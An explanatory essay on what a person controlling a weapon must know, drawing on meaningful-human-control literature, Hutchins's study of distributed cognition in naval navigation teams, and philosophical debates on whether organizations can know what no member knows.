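# Distributed cognition and organizational knowledge in the control of weapons

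## What a person in control of a weapon is supposed to know

Many governments, lawyers and campaigners say that weapons used in war must be under human control, meaning that people, not machines, should make the decisions that lead to an attack. Most accounts of human control include a knowledge condition, which requires whoever controls a weapon to know enough about the target, the surroundings and how the weapon behaves. A person who fires a weapon without knowing what it will hit or who is nearby has little control beyond pulling the trigger.

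In a modern attack, few people know everything that a person in control of a weapon is supposed to know. Analysts study the target, engineers write the software that recognizes it, testers measure how often the software errs, an operator watches the weapon in flight and a commander approves the attack. Two research terms help to describe such arrangements. Distributed cognition is the study of thinking tasks that people and instruments carry out together, with the whole system as the unit of analysis. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed it by watching navigation teams at work on naval ships. Organizational knowledge is what an organization holds in its people, records, software and routines, whether or not anyone can retrieve it when needed. Both are relevant to deciding who has to know what in a single engagement, which is one use of a weapon against one target or group of targets,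 from selection to effect.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Debate about what a person in control of a weapon should know mostly uses the term "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a primer for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, traces the phrase to a 2013 paper on the United Kingdom's policy towards autonomous weapons by Article 36, a British non-governmental organization. By May 2014, according to the primer, the phrase had become a major theme of United Nations talks in Geneva. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper, Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes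 derived the requirement for human control from two premises: that people broadly regard a machine applying force with no human control at all as unacceptable, and that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They deliberately left the word "meaningful" open, as a placeholder for what states still had to negotiate.

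Horowitz and Scharre illustrate the second premise, which concerns knowledge, with a person who sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon. The person acts deliberately each time but has no information about what the action does.

### How much is enough

In 2013 Article 36 said, in wording that Horowitz and Scharre reproduce, that the operator "and others responsible for attack planning" need adequate information on the target area, the reasons for proposing a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. A year later the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, asked for more. It wanted the commander or operator to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and to be able to react to any change since the attack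 was planned.

Horowitz and Scharre reject the word "full". They point out that soldiers have fought without perfect, live awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a standard armies have rarely or never met does little to show what is new about autonomy. They start from weapons that people use today without controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers to make the decision. A pilot who bombs a fixed target on a planned mission may have had no part in choosing it, because lawyers, staff officers and commanders chose it beforehand. Horowitz and Scharre count both pilots as being in control, and they draw three components of control from such cases. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, they have enough information to ensure that their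 actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, designers, testers and trainers have made sure that the operators can control the weapon effectively.

"Sufficient" here means enough for a person to make an informed decision about the lawfulness of their own action. Horowitz and Scharre concede that not every operator in the chain of decisions needs complete information. People may rely on decisions that others have made, provided that the reliance is not "blind trust", and each person is responsible for their own part. This describes military practice well, but Horowitz and Scharre give no test for distinguishing blind trust from ordinary trust, and they do not show that a series of individually well-informed actions produces a well-informed attack.

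Autonomy makes the condition harder to meet. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where, because the surroundings trigger the weapon. The user therefore has to forecast its effects. Boulanin and colleagues ask that the user have "reasonable certainty" about those effects in the specific environment of use, which means understanding the environment, understanding how the weapon functions, and being able to foresee how the two will interact.

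The easiest knowledge to lose is how the weapon and the terrain interact. An expert on the weapon and an expert on the terrain can both be fully competent without either being able to say how this weapon will behave on this terrain.

Boulanin and colleagues require the user to be able to predict the weapon's operation and its foreseeable consequences, but not to understand its inner workings deeply. That is enough so long as all goes well. When a complex system fails, a user without deeper understanding may be unable to work out what it is doing, a problem engineers know from airline cockpits as "automation surprise". Software that has learned its behaviour from data makes this worse, because it is typically far more opaque than software that follows written rules.

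Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, put the burden on the commander. They respond to the philosopher Susanne Burri, who holds that a conscientious commander can avoid wrongful harm by deploying autonomous weapons only where they are able to identify sufficient conditions for a permissible attack. That answer, they reply, presupposes that the commander can make an "epistemic assessment": a judgement, for each battlefield situation, of what the weapon is capable of and what will come of using it. The assessment may leave some risk of a bad outcome. To say how much the commander must know, they take up a definition of control from another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that

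- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur, in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur.

Amoroso and Tamburrini read a requirement of knowledge into this definition through the words "relevantly similar". To conclude that she has this kind of control, the commander must be able to say with high confidence that the battlefield matches, in every respect that matters, the picture on which she bases her forecast. The less complete that picture is, the weaker her grounds for this conclusion. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. In that time the enemy may move a radar from an empty field to a site near a school, so a picture that was accurate at launch can be wrong by the time of the strike. For this reason,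 they reject the view, which they attribute to the Dutch government, that commanders exercise enough control by deciding well at the planning stage. They accept that this view has some use for targets whose existence and position planners have established in advance with reasonable certainty.

These standards differ. Horowitz and Scharre ask whether a person can judge if an act is lawful, Boulanin and colleagues ask whether the user can foresee the weapon's effects, and Amoroso and Tamburrini ask how well a person's mental picture matches conditions in the field. Someone could meet the first standard by relying on a lawyer's clearance and fail the other two.

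### Ignorance as an excuse, and the duty to find out

The link between knowledge and control is much older than autonomous weapons. A person answers for an act only if they knew what they were doing. Aristotle holds in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that someone who acts in ignorance of the particular circumstances does not act voluntarily, and one of his examples is a man who sets off a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked. The man caused the shot, but it was not fully his deed because he did not know what he was doing. He may still deserve blame for handling the catapult carelessly, but that is a separate charge of failing to find out what he should have known.

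International criminal law requires a mental element, intent or knowledge, before it punishes anyone for a war crime. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider what happens when an autonomous weapon strikes the wrong people. The commander can plead that the weapon made a bizarre error of perception that she could not have foreseen. The engineers, the programmers and those who reviewed the weapon before its approval can each point to their limited role, or to the impossibility of testing for every battlefield. These pleas may all be true, in which case nobody is criminally responsible. The argument is about guilt, but it depends on who knew what, because each person's excuse is that they lacked knowledge that, in some cases at least, a colleague had.

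The law of armed conflict also obliges people to reduce their ignorance. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects, and that they have no special protection. They must refrain from an attack that they may expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one.

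Roff and Moyes read "those who plan or decide" as placing the duty on human beings, who must use their own judgement for each attack. They say the duty applies at the tactical level, the lowest at which someone has to make a legal judgement, so a general cannot fulfil it by approving the whole campaign. But they also describe the law as addressed to human agents "whether individually or collectively", and they expect a wider system of people and machines to produce the information a user needs.

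How demanding the duty is depends on which of these readings one takes. For an operator with two minutes and one screen, "everything feasible" may mean only a second look at the image. For the armed force as a whole, it is surely feasible to consult a test report in its own files. The duty to stop is ambiguous in the same way, because a mistake can be apparent to one person in the chain but not to the person who could cancel the attack.

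### Who normally holds which piece

The table below lists five kinds of knowledge needed for one engagement. Armed forces differ in how they divide the work, so the right-hand column shows who usually holds each kind.

| What someone must know | The question it answers | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the target | Is this a military objective, and is it still one? | Intelligence analysts |
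| Civilians nearby | Who else could the attack harm? | Analysts, surveillance crews, troops close to the target |
| Weapon behaviour | What will the weapon do, and how often does it err? | Engineers and testers; operators, as far as their training covers it |
| Present conditions | What are the weather, the light and the activity at the site now? | Operators and surveillance crews |
| Legal limits | What harm and what risk of error may this attack carry? | Commanders and their legal advisers |

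People also acquire this knowledge at different times. Boulanin and colleagues follow a weapon from study and development through acquisition, which includes testing, to deployment, use and later assessment. What the engineer learned may be years old when the operator uses the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues insist that decisions in the early phases cannot replace control at the point of use, because people can judge the particular attack only then.

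Spreading the work over several people is partly a safety measure. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose research on robots in military operations Boulanin and colleagues cite, found that one person cannot effectively monitor a system's critical functions, its surroundings and its technical state all at the same time. They proposed a formula for the number of people needed:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

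Here N_h is the number of humans, N_v the number of vehicles and N_p the number of payloads on them, and the last term adds a safety officer. A single vehicle with a single payload therefore needs three people. Errors go unnoticed when there are too few people, and coordination suffers when there are too many. Boulanin and colleagues accept the case for several supervisors but warn that the division of roles must reinforce the power to control the weapon, not dilute it. The formula covers only the people who run the system during an operation and leaves out everyone who learned something about the weapon before it reached them.

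### A constructed example: the depot

The following case and its figures are invented. A commander sends a loitering munition against a vehicle depot. The munition is a small flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, and its software identifies military vehicles in its camera images. The commander has decided that the attack may go ahead only if no more than 5% of the software's identifications are false. Four other people know this limit, and each of them also knows one other thing.

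- The analyst knows that the depot was in military use a month ago.
- The engineer knows that the recognition software relies on features that dust hides.
- The tester knows that false identifications rise from 2% in clear air to 15% in dust.
- The operator knows that it is dusty today.

The tester's figure and the operator's observation together give an error rate of 15% for today, three times the limit, so the attack should stop. The inference is simple, but nobody has all the information needed to make it. The tester does not know the weather at the depot. The operator can see the dust but has no reason to mention it, because she does not know that it affects the software. The engineer could explain why dust is a problem, but does not know how large the effect is or that there is dust at the depot. The analyst's information raises a separate doubt, because an army can leave a depot in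 a month and the building may no longer be a lawful target. Nobody has told the commander about the test results or the dust.

Under Horowitz and Scharre's version of the knowledge condition, one can fault the operator's training, which should have taught her the weapon's limitations. But they also let her rely on the people who approved the software, and from her position this reliance looks ordinary. Amoroso and Tamburrini would find that the commander cannot make the required assessment, because she pictures the battlefield with clear air. Boulanin and colleagues define the "user" as a person or a group of persons, but the group includes only those who plan, decide on or carry out the attack, and the tester did none of these things. Even the users' pooled knowledge therefore lacks the 15% figure, which is included only if one counts the whole organization as the party that knows.

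Must one person meet the knowledge condition, or can the organization meet it? Both answers have drawbacks. If one person must hold all the relevant knowledge, then the pilot on the planned mission probably fails the condition, along with a large share of the attacks that Horowitz and Scharre treat as properly controlled. A weaker version would require only that at least one human have a suitable understanding, as the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven do in their tracing condition. If the organization can meet the condition just by holding the facts somewhere, then facts held at the depot are enough, even though the munition still strikes. Anyone who prefers the organizational answer must therefore explain what an organization needs, beyond holding the separate facts, to count as knowing. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can know something that none of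 its members knows.

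## How a ship's navigation team computes what no member computes alone

In the depot example, four people each held a fact relevant to the attack, and nothing in the organization brought them together. A navigation team on the bridge of a large ship combines its members' observations every few minutes. One sailor reads an angle, another writes it down, another draws it on a chart, and the officer who directs the ship's movements receives a position that none of them worked out alone. Hutchins's account of such teams became the standard example of distributed cognition.

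### From the engine room to the bridge

Hutchins came to the subject by accident. In November 1980 he was aboard a Navy ship to study what the crew of the steam plant knew and how they went about knowing it. Hutchins (1995) recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* that he went up to the bridge for the last few hours of the voyage, partly for fresh air. He logged 61 engine and helm commands in the 75 minutes it took to dock in Seattle, but the navigation team held his attention. In 1984, as a civilian psychologist at a Navy research centre in San Diego, he began to study navigation in earnest. He meant to study how individuals think at work, but after his first period at sea he concluded that the thinking he was watching was spread over several people. The names of the book's main ship, the USS *Palau*, and its crew are invented, but the conversations are transcripts of audio recordings.

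Hutchins treats the team and its instruments together as the unit that computes. He calls it computation when information passes from one medium to the next, from a view through a telescope to a spoken number to a pencil line, changing form until it becomes the answer to a question. He counts what happens inside each sailor's head as part of this larger computation but makes no other special claim about it. He also claims that a group has abilities and weaknesses that nobody could predict by studying its members one at a time.

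On the open sea, one person usually does all the navigation. The team assembles when the ship enters or leaves port, because the calculations there have to be done faster than one person can do them. An experienced navigator could do any job on the team, but not all of them at once. In the depot example, by contrast, nobody could have done the work of the analyst, the engineer and the tester, even with unlimited time.

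### One position fix

Navigators call a determination of the ship's position a "fix". In *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe a team of up to ten people who usually produce a new fix every three minutes.

The round begins with three landmarks the team has already identified, such as a lighthouse, a water tower and the end of a pier. They should lie in clearly different directions, because lines that cross at a narrow angle locate the ship poorly. At this stage the landmarks are represented by names and printed symbols. The plotter, who works at the chart, knows where each symbol is, and the sailors outside have to know which tower on the skyline a name refers to.

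Two of those sailors stand on opposite sides of the ship, each with an alidade, a telescopic sight that shows a compass scale along with the view. When the recorder on the bridge announces the moment, they read the bearing of each landmark, which is its direction in degrees clockwise from north, given as three digits such as 045. To take a good reading, a sailor must recognize the landmark, aim at it and read the scale, but need not think of 045 as "north-east". Seifert and Hutchins (1989) observe in *Learning from Error* that the bearing may be no more than a string of digits to the person at the sight.

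The sailor reports the digits over a telephone circuit. Spoken numbers don't last, so the recorder writes them in a log and repeats them aloud for the plotter. The recorder has to know which number belongs to which landmark. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the water depth under the ship, which the team can compare with the depth printed on the chart.

The plotter turns the digits back into a direction by setting the bearing on a one-armed protractor called a hoey. He lines the hoey up with the landmark on the chart and draws a line back towards the ship, which must lie somewhere along it. Three landmarks give three lines, which in practice enclose a small triangle, and the plotter marks the ship's position inside it. He has to understand what a bearing means in space, but he may do all this without looking outside.

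Next the team extends the ship's track at its present course and speed to where the ship should be at the next fix, which sailors call dead reckoning. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, describes a shortcut for finding the speed. Under the "three-minute rule", the speed in knots is the number of yards the ship covers in three minutes divided by 100, so a ship that has moved 1,000 yards is doing about 10 knots. The rule works because a nautical mile is about 2,025 yards and three minutes are a twentieth of an hour, which makes one knot roughly 101 yards every three minutes. The sailor can use the rule without knowing this, because its inventor already did the algebra. The projected position also helps the team choose landmarks for the next fix.

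The navigator and his assistant supervise the work and understand every step, but they work mainly from the chart and the log. According to Keller and Bazerman, nobody on the bridge is aware of everything happening at any one moment. Whether the team itself "knows" the ship's position remains a philosophical question.

### What the third line is for

Two lines are enough to locate a ship, and a third exposes mistakes. In a constructed example, landmarks lie to the north, north-east and east of a ship, each two nautical miles (3,704 metres) away. The correct bearings are 000, 045 and 090, and the three lines meet at a single point, the ship's true position.

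Now the sailor misreads the north-eastern landmark by 3° and reports 048. The plotter's line still runs through the landmark but misses the ship by

distance × sin(error) = 3,704 m × sin 3° ≈ 194 m

The north and east lines still cross at the ship, but the false line crosses both of them to form a triangle with sides of about 261, 290 and 390 metres. The plotter can see from the triangle that at least one bearing is wrong, though not yet which one, and he can ask for the readings again. With only two landmarks he would have had no warning. If he had used just the northern and eastern landmarks, with the same 3° error on the northern one, the lines would have crossed at a single point 194 metres west of the ship.

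The check works less well when all the bearings share one error. A compass fault that adds 3° to every reading moves the crossing of the north and east lines to 274 metres from the ship. The north-eastern line passes only 80 metres from that crossing, so the triangle is much smaller than before although the position is worse. If the north-eastern landmark were 2.8 miles away instead of two, the ship and the three landmarks would lie on one circle. By the inscribed angle theorem, the three shifted lines would then meet at a single wrong point and form no triangle.

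Navigators therefore check the compass separately. *Gyrocompass Error*, a page from a US Navy training manual, states that most normally functioning gyrocompasses are off by no more than 2°. It requires the quartermaster, the sailor responsible for navigation, to determine the error at least once a day at sea. The measured depth and the projected position may also reveal an error shared by the three bearings just taken, because neither depends on those bearings. Radar provides another comparison. In a forum thread named after Hutchins's 1990 chapter, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a mariner who saw the procedure on Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 confirms Hutchins's description and adds that a separate team in the ship's combat information centre plotted the position by radar at the same time.

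### Who catches the mistakes

Seifert and Hutchins studied real operations aboard several ships and recorded many of them on audio or video tape. All the teams did their job satisfactorily, but the recordings revealed surprisingly high rates of error. The teams themselves detected and corrected virtually all of the errors, so the finished positions did not show how many there had been. *Learning from Error* gives no counts, so "virtually all" is a judgement from close observation rather than a measured rate. The researchers would also have missed any mistake that left no trace in the log or on the tapes.

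Seifert and Hutchins name four things a person needs in order to detect an error:

- Access: the person can see or hear the faulty action, or some sign of it.
- Knowledge or expectation: the person knows how the work should go, or what result to expect, and so has something to compare it with.
- Attention: the person is actually watching, and compares what happens with what should happen.
- Perspective: the person's own job makes this kind of discrepancy noticeable.

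Perspective is the least obvious of the four. Suppose a sailor swaps two digits and reports 054 instead of 045. Both are ordinary readings at the telescope, but on the chart the swap moves the plotted line by nearly 600 metres at a range of two miles, and the plotter can hardly miss it.

Sailors' access to one another's work depends on the layout of the bridge and the habits of the crew. University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a summary of Hutchins's case for designers of cooperative systems, describes four connected work areas close enough together for senior sailors to oversee, help with and take over the work of others. Sailors catch many errors just by overhearing them, but people who can hear everything are also easier to distract. Heavy workload is a bigger problem, because tired or hurried people make more mistakes and have less attention to spare for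 catching those of their colleagues.

Sailors gain their knowledge over their careers. Novices start with the simplest jobs, gathering data, and move on to processing it, so their careers follow the same path as the information. Whoever receives a bearing has usually taken bearings in an earlier post and knows how they go wrong. Seifert and Hutchins stress that this overlap is not a necessary feature of such systems and that apparently nobody planned it.

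Having done the junior job also helps a senior see why a mistake happened. In one incident, a novice had to say how far west a ship already west of the harbour could go at noon and still be back by 1600. He marked the distance it could travel in four hours, measured from the harbour entrance. A more experienced quartermaster watching him saw at once that he had calculated how far the ship could go instead of when it had to turn back. With invented figures, a ship that makes 10 knots and is 10 miles out at noon would reach his mark, 40 miles out, at 1500 and get home at 1900. The right method is to subtract the hour needed to return from the present position and spend half of the remaining three hours going west.

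Some ships add an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations but watches how the others do them. He also checks whether the result fits the world outside, which people absorbed in digits and pencil lines may forget to do. A captain has a similar role. Using an evaluator takes a skilled person away from the work, and he often notices an error later than someone doing the calculation would. Seifert and Hutchins know of no way to quantify such trade-offs.

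The technical-report version of *Learning from Error* describes another trade-off. Sailors at the sights often act as "meter readers" and pass on numbers that a glance at the harbour would have shown to be implausible. Showing the full 360° circle instead of the compass's partial scale might remind them that the number is a direction. But a sailor who expects a certain direction may then read it off the scale even if it is wrong. A sailor who doesn't know what the others expect is worse at catching his own errors, but his report stays independent of their expectations.

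### When the gyrocompass failed

On one trip through San Diego harbour, the *Palau*'s gyrocompass, which supplies true north to the sights, failed. The sailors could still measure relative bearings, the angles from the ship's bow. To convert a relative bearing to a true one, someone had to add the heading shown by the magnetic compass and two corrections: deviation, the error caused by the ship's own magnetism, and variation, the local difference between magnetic and true north.

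true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

If the total is 360° or more, the navigator subtracts 360°. With invented values of 70°, 320°, 2° and 13°, the total is 405°, which gives a true bearing of 045°.

Working out three landmarks separately takes nine additions. But the last three terms are the same for every landmark as long as the ship holds its heading, so someone who adds them first needs only five additions, two for those terms and one for each landmark. Though this is easy to see at a desk, the team on the *Palau* had to find a workable routine while the ship was moving and fixes were due. According to UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, a reading guide to Hutchins's chapter on the episode, the team went through 13 different orderings of the terms, and no one's overall picture of the team's work guided the changes. The order depended partly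 on which numbers were available at the time.

Eventually the work settled into a stable pattern. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, argues that this pattern arose without reflection, as each person adapted to what looked like the demands of his own task. The participants may have understood it afterwards, but in his view the organization discovered it before any of them did.

A single incident on a single ship is limited evidence that the team "discovered" a method, but it does support the more modest claim that a group can settle on a sound method before any member could state it. For the knowledge condition, asking each member to describe the procedure may therefore underestimate what the group can do. The same process could also produce a bad method, because people who each make their own task easier will settle just as easily into a routine that gives wrong answers,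 unless something shows them that the answers are wrong. On the bridge, an addition error could show up as a triangle on the chart.

### Is it really computation?

Graham Button, a researcher at Xerox, admired the description of navigators at work in *Cognition in the Wild* but objected to its attempt to extend the concepts of cognitive science to social life (Button 1997, *Book Review*). He argues that one can remove all the computational language without weakening the description. Sociologists already had explanations of how people coordinate a division of labour. Talcott Parsons pointed to shared rules and norms, and Harold Garfinkel to the way people make their actions observable and reportable to one another. Button also thinks the computer is a false model of the mind and sees no reason why it should be a better model of society.

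In UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, another of the reading guides, Hutchins answers this last point by saying that cognitive science mistakenly ascribed the properties of social systems to the individuals in them. The French sociologist Bruno Latour, in his contribution to *Review Symposium*, also takes him to mean that computers may be a good description of social and cultural systems but not of the mind. On this view, the navigation team computes in the ordinary sense of the word, as did the rooms full of clerks whose job title was "computer" before the machines existed. One can accept this and still reject every computational theory of thought.

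To explain why a 3° error by one sailor produces a wide triangle on the chart, while the same error in the compass produces a narrow one or none, one has to treat the procedure as a calculation and follow a wrong input through it. Parsons's norms and Garfinkel's reportable actions help explain why a sailor speaks up, but not this difference. The computational description also lets Hutchins compare navigation systems. Micronesian navigators cross the ocean without charts or instruments by following the rising and setting of stars, and he can show that they and the US Navy solve the same problem with different representations.

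Button's doubt still holds on a point that matters for weapons. The knowledge condition requires understanding, and a description of how numbers travel through an organization can show that the system computes the right answer but cannot by itself establish that anyone understands it.

### What a weapons organization lacks

Of the four requirements, the depot operator had access and the tester had knowledge, but nobody had both. A ship's plotter has both, because the procedure ends with three lines on one sheet of paper.

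Members of a navigation team work within sight or earshot of one another, or on the same telephone circuit. In *Robust Embodied Navigation*, Hutchins draws on a later analysis of his videos to hypothesize that the team copes with disturbances partly because of how navigators use their bodies in the work. A crew around one console can have some of this advantage, but the tester and the operator of a weapon may never meet. More messages between them would not necessarily make up for this, since Hutchins's computer simulations suggest that more communication is not always better.

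Careers in the armed forces overlap only in part. A commander may once have operated the weapon or analysed intelligence, and can then judge whether an operator's report sounds right, but hardly any commander has trained recognition software. When a plotter hears an odd bearing, he can remember how he used to misread the scale himself. The commander has no comparable experience to help him recognise that the software's reported error rate of 2% is too low for a dusty day.

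Feedback is also slower and poorer in weapons control than in navigation. A ship moving at 10 knots covers about 1,000 yards between fixes, and each fix gives the team a new chance to discover an error. An engagement may offer no second chance, and its result can be ambiguous, since a burnt-out civilian lorry may look much like a burnt-out military one from the air.

Navigation itself becomes fragile without this feedback. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket after the antenna cable of its satellite receiver came loose. The receiver went on supplying positions by dead reckoning, and the officers did not notice for more than a day. *On Your Watch*, a study of the accident, concludes that automation creates new ways to make errors and delays the chance to detect them. Like Hutchins's sailors, the officers could have checked their position against independent evidence,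 but they no longer did so often or carefully enough.

A lighthouse stays at its charted position, and the geometry of three lines is the same in every harbour. Targets, however, move, like the radar in Amoroso and Tamburrini's example, and the error rate of recognition software changes with conditions that its testers may not have tried. A commander has no simple rule for predicting how much a given amount of dust will affect the software's output.

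Finally, the sailors Hutchins watched had no opponent. Navigators lose this advantage in wartime, when coastal states put out their lighthouses, and attackers never have it. An enemy who fills a depot with dummy vehicles can make the camera's images, the analyst's report and the operator's report wrong in the same way. They then agree, as three bearings can when the compass is wrong, and a commander who takes the agreement as confirmation will be more confident in a mistake.

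## Whether a group can know what none of its members knows

People often say that the police knew about a suspect, or that a ministry knew about a weak bridge, without having any particular officer or official in mind. Philosophers disagree about what makes such statements true. Some treat them as shorthand for claims about what the group's members know, while others hold that a group can know things no member has ever thought about.

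The depot example and a variant of it are equally useful for comparing their accounts. In the variant, the air at the depot is clear, so the software's error rate is 2% and the attack is within the commander's 5% limit. The tester has the same figures, the operator can see the weather, and again nobody combines the two before the commander orders the attack.

On the dusty day the error rate is 15%, which is too high. The armed force cannot know that the rate is acceptable, because nobody can know something false, but it might know that the rate is too high. On the clear day the rate is acceptable, and the armed force holds the information that proves it. If holding this information is enough for knowledge, the attack on the clear day meets this part of the knowledge condition even though the commander is guessing.

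### Adding up what the members know

On the summative view, a group's knowledge is only the knowledge of its members. Versions differ on how many members have to know something for the group to know it, from one to some large share. The view's main attraction is that it explains what groups know without supposing that a group has a mind of its own. It also easily explains how knowledge affects what a group does, because a member who knows something can act on it. Nobody at the depot knows the day's error rate, so on this view the armed force doesn't know it either, whether the air is dusty or clear.

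Two examples suggest that a group can fail to know something that all its members know. *Who Knows?*, a post on a London School of Economics blog, describes jurors who each have enough reliable evidence to know that the defendant is guilty, while the jury, following the standards that apply to it, does not. This could happen if all the jurors had learned of the guilt from something that the judge ruled inadmissible. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, imagine a basketball team and a chess club with exactly the same members. Every member may know a certain chess opening, but the basketball team as such does not, because its practices have nothing to do with learning or using chess.

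Hiller and Randall also argue that a group can know what no member knows. In one of their examples, a society of 1,000 people wants to know the first million digits of pi. Each person memorizes a different run of 1,000 digits, and a sheet of paper lists their names in the right order. No human memory could hold the whole sequence, yet the society arguably knows it. If the sheet burned, the society would lose this knowledge, although no member had forgotten anything. A defender of the summative view can reply that being able to recite the digits is not the same as knowing them.

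### Knowledge by agreement

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members have jointly committed themselves to believing it as a body, whatever each of them thinks in private. A committee that settles on a compromise estimate of enemy strength may in this sense believe a figure that none of its members would have chosen alone. According to *Science as collective knowledge* (2013), Gilbert applies this idea to science, holding that scientific knowledge is social because it includes the collective beliefs of scientific communities.

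The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that Gilbert's view puts belief too much under the group's control. A committee can resolve to accept that a bridge is safe because that would be convenient, whereas a person cannot decide to believe it for that reason. Gilbert's defenders can answer that acceptance yields only belief, and that knowledge also requires truth and good grounds. But a group that decides together what to accept can also decide which evidence to leave out, so the same objection applies to its grounds.

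Nobody at the depot has proposed or agreed on a view about dust, so joint acceptance gives the same verdict as counting. The account describes a planning staff quite well, since staffs adopt estimates and approve targets in meetings. It is of little use for facts that emerge after the last meeting, such as the weather over the target.

### Information that an organization can use

The philosopher of science Alexander Bird starts from what an organization does with information. His 2010 article *Social Knowing*, which Hiller and Randall quote, lists three features of a group that can know:

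- It characteristically produces statements, which can be true or false.
- It has mechanisms whose function is to make those statements true, or at least more likely to be true.
- The statements feed into the group's actions or into its further thinking.

Bird's main example is the scientific community. Scientists publish papers, referees filter them, and the findings influence policy and later research. An armed force has the same features, since analysts and testers write reports, reviewers check them, and orders depend on them.

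Before asking what a group knows, we have to ask when several people form a group rather than just a number of individuals. *When is There a Group that Knows?* (Bird 2014) answers this with ideas from distributed cognition and from the sociology of Émile Durkheim. Povich explains in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* that Bird thinks the division of cognitive labour makes scientists depend on one another, and that this dependence makes them a single social subject. By that standard, the engineer and the tester could belong to the same group as the commander even if a private company employed them. The dependence is uneven, though, because the operator needs the tester's work far more than the tester needs the operator's.

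Bird uses two invented scientists to distinguish what a group knows from what its members know. Dr Q makes a discovery and dies without publishing it. Dr N publishes hers in a reputable journal, but after her death everyone forgets the result. Nobody alive has either result in mind, yet Bird holds that the scientific community knows Dr N's result, because publication made it accessible to other scientists, but not Dr Q's. In *Knowing science*, Bird (2022) treats scientific knowledge in general as the knowledge of the scientific community.

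In one passage of the 2010 article, Bird says that accessibility distinguishes social knowledge from knowledge that only some or many individuals have. Lackey turned his remarks into a definition, on which a group knows a truth if and only if it has the three features and the information is accessible to the members who need it. Povich accepts this definition but points out that Bird never stated necessary and sufficient conditions. On a generous reading, the definition implies that the armed force knew the error rate on both days, since anyone could have asked the tester for the figures and the operator about the weather.

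### Three police officers and a missing boy

Lackey gives an example with almost the same structure as the depot case. Three Chicago police officers each know something the other two do not. One knows that a seven-year-old boy is missing. The second, who lives next door to the family, knows that the boy was wearing a Frida Kahlo T-shirt that morning. The third has seen a child in such a shirt walking with a man in a park.

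The officers could have worked out by talking to one another that the child in the park was probably the missing boy. Lackey thinks it is wrong to conclude that the police department knew this. At most, the department should have known, like a person who has good reason to open an envelope but leaves it shut. A definition that counts all accessible information as known cannot distinguish someone who knows from someone who ought to have found out.

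Hiller and Randall defend a version of Bird's view, but they concede this case. A person who knows three facts and never draws the inference does not know the conclusion, and neither does a police department that has no way of combining its officers' reports. They then add a central computer to the example. Every officer must file a report, and the computer combines the reports and prints the result when the evidence on a missing boy reaches a preset standard. In their view, the department now knows where the boy probably is, even if a clerk hands the printout to the mayor without reading it. If the computer breaks down and nobody notices, the department does not know, although every officer is in the same state of mind as before.

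The depot organization resembles the police department without the computer. On Hiller and Randall's account, it could know the error rate only if it had a routine or device that combined the weather with the tester's figures, such as a launch system that detected dust, looked up the error rate and raised an alarm. Without one, the organization doesn't know the error rate on either day, and it stays within the commander's limit on the clear day by luck.

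### Acting on what nobody has in mind

Lackey's other main objection relies on the principle that if someone knows something, it is rational for them to act as if it is true. She also assumes that a group does something only if at least one member's actions contribute to it. Suppose that officials approve a drug whose safety depends on Dr N's forgotten result. None of them has heard of the result, so the approval is a lucky guess rather than a rational decision. By Lackey's principle, the scientific community does not know the result.

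Lackey makes the same point with a United Nations population commission whose 47 members each enter data into a computer. The computer calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and sends the finding to the *New York Times* before any member has seen it. If the members had to vote that day on more money for programmes for Latinos, they would have no reason to vote yes. She also questions whether the automatic message is an action of the commission, any more than the opening of a lift door is an action.

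Povich replies that acting on knowledge differs from merely acting in accordance with it. Knowledge makes an action rational only if it helps cause the action, and Dr N's paper played no part in the drug's approval. It would have played a part if an automated system had found the paper, checked its statistics and recommended the drug, and an official had then clicked "approve". Hiller and Randall suggest a similar arrangement for the commission, whose members could decide in advance to vote for the money if the birth rate was rising, and leave an intern to press the button without seeing the data.

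These replies may rescue the claim that the group knows, but they make it hard to use that claim in an account of human control. The intern is in much the same position as the person in Horowitz and Scharre's example who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Hiller and Randall use such a person to show that a group can act on knowledge nobody in it has, but Horowitz and Scharre's example is meant to illustrate a lack of control. An armed force could therefore know a great deal, in Bird's sense, while nobody in it had meaningful control over an attack.

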